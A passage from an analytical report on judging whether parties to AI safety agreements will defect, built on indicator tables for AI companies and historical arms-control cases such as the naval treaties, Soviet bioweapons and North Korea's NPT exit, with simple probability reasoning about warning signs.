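| Competitor clause | OpenAI and Google DeepMind can count rivals' weaker safeguards; Anthropic promises delay only in some situations | Towards defection once a capable rival relaxes | Easy: a company can rewrite its policy or keep a strict one until it matters |
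| Dropped pause pledge | Four leading developers weakened theirs | Slightly towards defection, but mostly a sign of shared pressure | Easy: an exploiter could leave the pledge in place and ignore it |
| High compliance score | OpenAI on the 2023 commitments, Anthropic on the 2026 index | Slightly towards cooperation | Fairly easy: publishing the right documents raises the score |
| Pause in training | OpenAI's 11 days in September 2026 | Slightly towards cooperation | Easy if short, hard if it lasts for months |
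| Continuing cost of monitoring | About 20% more computing power at OpenAI | Towards cooperation if it lasts | Moderate: outsiders can't easily see the monitoring |
| Refusal of a valuable contract | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Towards keeping stated limits, with little bearing on a race | Hard: the money is gone |
| Evaluators inside the company | OpenAI's four agreements | Towards cooperation; removing a critical evaluator would point strongly the other way | Fairly hard while evaluators can publish |
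| Disclosure of incidents | Admissions after the Hugging Face attack | Prompt reports towards cooperation, long delays towards defection | Easy until a victim or court finds the rest |
| Compliance with the White House Accord | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Almost none for OpenAI and Anthropic, some for xAI | Easy: a lenient auditor would satisfy it |
| Independent control over managers | Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation | Towards cooperation if it has overruled managers | Moderate: formal powers may go unused |
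| Shortage of money | Cash, losses and plans to raise funds | Towards defection during a long pause | Hard where auditors check the accounts |
| Departures of safety staff | Resignations from OpenAI in 2024 | Towards defection if well above normal turnover | Moderate: a company can restrict what leavers say |

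## Warning signs before past treaty defections

The record of agreements that members had reason to break is longer in arms control than in AI. Several arms control treaties ended long ago, so historians can compare what observers saw beforehand with what happened.

### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of five powers and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. The notice, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, took effect after 31 December 1936. (Finke places it at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was not yet 13 years old.)

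Japan's exit from the naval treaty surprised hardly anyone. *The Times* of London called it "universally foreseen", according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, and The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) said the event itself changed little after so many predictions. Papers Past's *Drawn Closer Together*, a news report from late November, shows that Japan's ambassador in Washington had announced the decision at least five weeks beforehand.

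Other signs had been visible for years. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. Naval officers who resented the treaties helped murder a prime minister in 1932, and over the next two years the navy minister forced out admirals who had supported the limits. The purge may have been the most useful sign, because it removed the people most likely to argue for staying in the treaties. But most of these events came from the same nationalist turn in Japanese politics, so an observer who multiplied their likelihood ratios would have counted that turn several times.

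In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Observers believed that Japan wanted this but doubted its claim to be serving peace. The Spectator called that claim "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy", since the treaty already provided for a conference that could have agreed lower limits.

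They were less successful at predicting what Japan would do once the treaty no longer bound it. Before the treaty expired, Japan's navy was already designing battleships of more than 60,000 tons, well over the treaty limit of 35,000. It began building the first, the *Yamato*, behind screens in 1937, and American naval intelligence was still underestimating the ship's size during the war.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

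President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. According to the University of Maryland's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and the convention took effect in March 1975.

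Outsiders could learn almost nothing about Soviet intentions from the Soviet signature, because without inspections a state planning to cheat could sign as easily as one planning to comply. The lack of inspections was not a reliable sign of cheating either, since the United States accepted the same text and intended to comply.

The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when a disease, probably anthrax, killed people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department sent to Moscow in March 1980, American agencies reasoned that the laboratory had released more of the agent than peaceful work would need. They also noted that Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics but had kept silent about this one. All the agencies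 except the State Department concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but did not think it proved current production.

By 1986 the US government was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. It had therefore suspected the violation for years but didn't know the programme's scale, which is a milder failure than missing the programme altogether. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many under civilian cover, whose full extent came out only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Alibek, in *Biohazard*, recalls stocks of hundreds of tons of anthrax.

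History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that even after the first defection, Soviet officials rebuffed Western protests and decided to keep concealing the program. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea secretly cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before openly leaving it. It joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not conclude the required inspection agreement until 1992, years after the deadline. Inspectors then took samples that contradicted its account of how often it had separated plutonium, which can be used to make a bomb. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked in February 1993 to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave.

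The refusal was strong evidence because the agency had a specific reason for asking about the two waste sites. A state with nothing to hide might have worried about spies, but it would probably not have left the treaty to keep inspectors away from those sites.

North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and froze its plutonium plants under a 1994 agreement with the United States. In late 2002, after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and that many other treaty members do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

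Other governments had therefore had good reason to be suspicious for over a decade. They disagreed about what to do, and each option was dangerous or slow, so the inspectors' early discovery did little to speed up an effective response.

### Two American exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. Congress had already made national missile defence official policy in 1999, and George W. Bush had campaigned for it. In May 2001 he said publicly that the country had to move beyond the treaty. American incentives had also changed, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States now worried about missiles from states such as North Korea.

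Donald Trump gave similarly clear warning before he left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. He had attacked it throughout his 2016 campaign. In October 2017 he refused to certify to Congress that it served American interests, and in January 2018 he threatened to leave unless European governments helped change it. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, so Iran could not have used its own compliance to predict the American exit.

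An Iranian analyst in mid-2016 could have done better by watching the American election. Suppose Trump had a 30% chance of winning, and would then leave with a probability of 80%, while his opponent would leave with a probability of 5%. The overall chance of an exit was

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, or about 28%.

It rose to 80% on election night, although the United States had done nothing under the agreement that day. The status quo label would not have predicted either exit.

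### A treaty that hostile rivals kept

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both countries met its limits by the 2018 deadline, and each country's inspectors continued to visit the other's bases until the pandemic stopped them in 2020, despite events in 2014 that gave observers reason to expect the treaty to fail. That year, Russia annexed Crimea, the United States imposed sanctions, and American officials accused Russia of breaking the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles.

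New START required little of Russia, whose 1,537 deployed warheads were already below the limit when the treaty began. It also gave Russia information about American forces that it could not easily get otherwise. The missile ban, by contrast, denied Russia a class of weapon that several of its neighbours had. Classing Russia as either a complier or a defector would therefore have produced the wrong forecast for one of the two treaties. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

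The entries below are judgements, and they benefit from hindsight.

| Case | Incentive to defect | Classification | Stated goals | Depth of ties | Costly signals of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties | Strong: wanted parity | Revisionist | Open demand to end the ratio | Deep limits, but Japan was leaving the League | None recent; it purged the treaty's supporters |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Strong: no inspections | Usually revisionist | Supported the ban | Deep promise, no verification | None |
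| North Korea, nuclear weapons | Strong: isolated and insecure | Revisionist | Denied wanting a bomb | Few ties, late inspections | Froze plutonium plants in 1994 |
| United States, ABM Treaty | Rising: new threats, weaker rival | Status quo | Open wish for missile defence | Deep limits, kept for decades | Long restraint, though the technology was poor |
| United States, Iran agreement | Mostly domestic | Status quo | Candidate promised to end it | Moderate: sanctions relief | Lifted sanctions, but could restore them |
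| United States and Russia, New START | Weak: limits suited both | Status quo and revisionist | Hostile in general, not to this treaty | Inspections, few other ties | Inspections, and American cuts |

Complaints about the particular treaty preceded all three cases that began as open exits, but general hostility was just as present under the treaty that survived. Stated goals gave no warning of the Soviet and North Korean violations. Incentives seem to fit every case, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who knows a state defected can nearly always find a reason it wanted to.

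### Six signs in four rising powers

A more systematic comparison comes from Rodin, in *A field guide for the jungle*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University. Rodin examined the United States, Japan, Germany and Russia as rising powers between the 1860s and 1941, and tested six observable signs of their motives:

- type of regime
- ideology
- concrete territorial demands
- patterns of alliance
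- military spending
- military doctrine

Revisionist states were more likely to have concrete territorial ambitions, an expansionist ideology, and a different type of regime from the status quo powers. Alliances, spending and doctrine are not on that list, which is another reason to distrust alliance scores and not to treat every military build-up as a sign of ambition.

Four countries are a small sample for testing six signs, even over 80 years, so some of the pattern could be coincidence. Britain, a parliamentary state, was the leading power for most of that time, so it is hard to tell whether the warning sign was a regime unlike the leading power's or an undemocratic one. Rodin also tested for revisionism in general. The Soviet Union had the same regime and ideology when it signed all its treaties, but it did not break them all. Signs that change this slowly can help A choose a prior for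 B, but A can't use them to predict when B will defect or from which agreement.

Concrete demands apply better to AI agreements than some other warning signs from past treaties do. A state that claims a particular province, or demands naval parity as Japan did, has named something that the existing order denies it. If party B to an AI agreement publicly insists on training systems as large as party A's biggest, and the agreement forbids this, A has a similar warning. A general wish to lead the world in AI is much weaker evidence that B will defect.

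### Leaders trust faces and agencies count weapons

Warning signs are less useful if officials don't look at them. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders and intelligence services in the same government tend to watch different signs. Leaders favour vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's weapons. She calls this the selective attention thesis.

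President Jimmy Carter and two of his advisers had the same information but reached different conclusions about Soviet intentions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, started with a more negative view of the Soviet Union than the others and decided in 1978 that its intervention in Ethiopia was part of a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism. Carter agreed with Vance until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June. Vance still considered the invasion mainly defensive.

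American intelligence agencies also disagreed with one another, but they inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet military strength. The stronger and more confident an agency thought the Soviet Union was, the more aggression it predicted. Yarhi-Milo points out that this reasoning could be circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces, then used those estimates to infer intentions.

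Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims had changed, and gave him context for Gorbachev's concessions. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never accepted that Soviet aims had changed. US intelligence agencies were also slow to revise their estimates, and the CIA failed to foresee Gorbachev's troop cuts or the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan.

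A personal impression can also be disastrously wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Hitler had promised to leave the rest of Czechoslovakia alone, but German troops occupied Prague six months later. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had warned in 1934 that Germany meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. He based his warning on Hitler's writings and on daily German speeches and teaching, which would not count as evidence under a strict theory of costly signals.

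Britain had mixed results when it tried to predict war by counting weapons. In April 1938 its military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin used the same kind of reasoning and correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939.

In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it abandoned the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. He was right to name his test in advance, but he chose a promise that Hitler did not need to break until late. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after he had taken Austria and Czechoslovakia and only four months before the war.

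A government judging an AI rival could be divided in the same way. Its president might rely on a friendly summit while its intelligence service counted the rival's AI chips, and each might think the other naive. If both wrote down beforehand which events would change their forecasts, they would at least learn whether they disagreed about B or were looking at different evidence.

### Missing a defector and punishing a cooperator

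A forecaster can trust B when B is about to defect, or treat B as a defector when it would have cooperated. Let M be the extra cost to A of trusting a defector, and F the extra cost of taking countermeasures against a cooperator. If p is the probability that B will defect, countermeasures are worthwhile when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

With M = 60 and F = 20, A should act once it puts the chance of defection above 25%. If countermeasures would start a race that B would otherwise have avoided, F might be 60, which raises the threshold to 50%. If B could also win permanently by defecting, M might be 540, and with F still at 60 the threshold falls to 10%. Two officials who agree on the evidence about B can therefore recommend opposite policies if they assign different values to M and F.

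When the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union wrongly believed, or at least acted as if it believed, that the American programme continued. The American government had let journalists watch it destroy its stocks. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that he had been shown too little. KGB briefings told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States still had a programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one too.

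The United States had encouraged this suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that in the late 1960s an American disinformation campaign falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". It probably wasn't the main cause of the suspicion. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, and that the Soviet programme's military champion found it useful to claim otherwise. Genuine disarmament can fail to reassure a rival when powerful people on the rival's side benefit from distrust.

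Strong suspicion can be reasonable and still be wrong. Iraq hid nuclear and biological work before 1991 and obstructed inspectors afterwards. In December 2001 American analysts estimated a 40–60% chance that its weapons programme included smallpox, though they rated their information as poor. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Analysts had good reason to strongly suspect Iraq because of its past, but they then treated gaps in the evidence as further signs of concealment.

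Early Cold War estimates contain a less harmful example. CIA's *Watching the Bear* quotes an August 1950 memorandum that cited Soviet military readiness as evidence that Soviet leaders might accept a substantial risk of war that year. They did not attack the West that year, but this does not show that there was no risk.

When A wrongly treats B as a defector and starts racing as a precaution, it may never discover the mistake, because B may race in response out of fear. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is an exploiter, and every exploiter and 80% of restrained actors would race in response, B's racing should raise A's estimate only to 24%. A's officials will probably feel vindicated anyway. But a defector that was wrongly trusted often reveals itself by attacking or leaving the treaty. Governments therefore remember more cases like Chamberlain's misplaced trust in Hitler than cases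 of wrongly accused rivals, and may become more suspicious than the full record would justify.

A can sometimes reduce both risks with a smaller response. It could request an inspection, which gives B a chance to clear itself, or prepare to resume its own work without starting, which leaves A less exposed if B refuses.

### Counting only the defectors that someone caught

Five of the six cases above ended in defection, so they can't show how often the same signs appear when states comply. They also leave out states that cheated without being detected. Both gaps would distort a likelihood ratio estimated from these cases.

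In an invented example with 100 members of various treaties, ten leave openly, ten cheat in secret and 80 comply. Nine of the open leavers, three of the secret cheats and 24 of the compliant members make hostile speeches. That is 60% of defectors and 30% of compliant members, so the true likelihood ratio for hostile speeches is 2.

If a historian finds none of the secret cheats and counts them as compliant, speeches will appear in 90% of known defectors (9 of 10) and 30% of apparent cooperators (27 of 90), a ratio of 3. But the speeches don't help predict secret cheating, since 30% of secret cheats and 30% of actual cooperators make them.

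Better research would list agreements that were similar when states signed them, then follow all of them, including the uneventful ones. This would still miss some secret violations, but historians could at least report results for open exits and secret breaches separately.

### When defectors know what others watch

A would-be defector will study past cases as well. The Soviet biological weapons programme hid much of its work behind Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. According to Zilinskas, the programme was more secret than the nuclear programme, and probably only a few members of the General Staff knew about it. North Korea's frozen plutonium plants were large and easy to watch, but enriching uranium required smaller buildings that gave off fewer signs.

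A clean record is also less reassuring when defectors learn to hide warning signs. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of defectors and 10% of cooperators. If A starts with a 20% estimate of defection and does not see the sign, the estimate should fall to 10%. If two thirds of the defectors that would have shown the sign learn to hide it, only 20% of defectors still show it, and its absence should lower A's estimate only to 18%.

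Some indicators are worth publishing because B can avoid showing them only by complying. For example, if A announces that it will treat the refusal of a short-notice inspection as a sign of cheating, B has to let the inspectors in to avoid suspicion. A should keep an indicator secret if B could avoid showing it and still cheat. For instance, if B knew that A was monitoring new power lines to its data centres, it could rent computing power abroad instead.

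However, secrecy makes the evidence harder to use. If one member accuses another without revealing how it knows, the rest may suspect that it is inventing an excuse to leave. If it reveals the method, it may win their support but lose the indicator for every later case.
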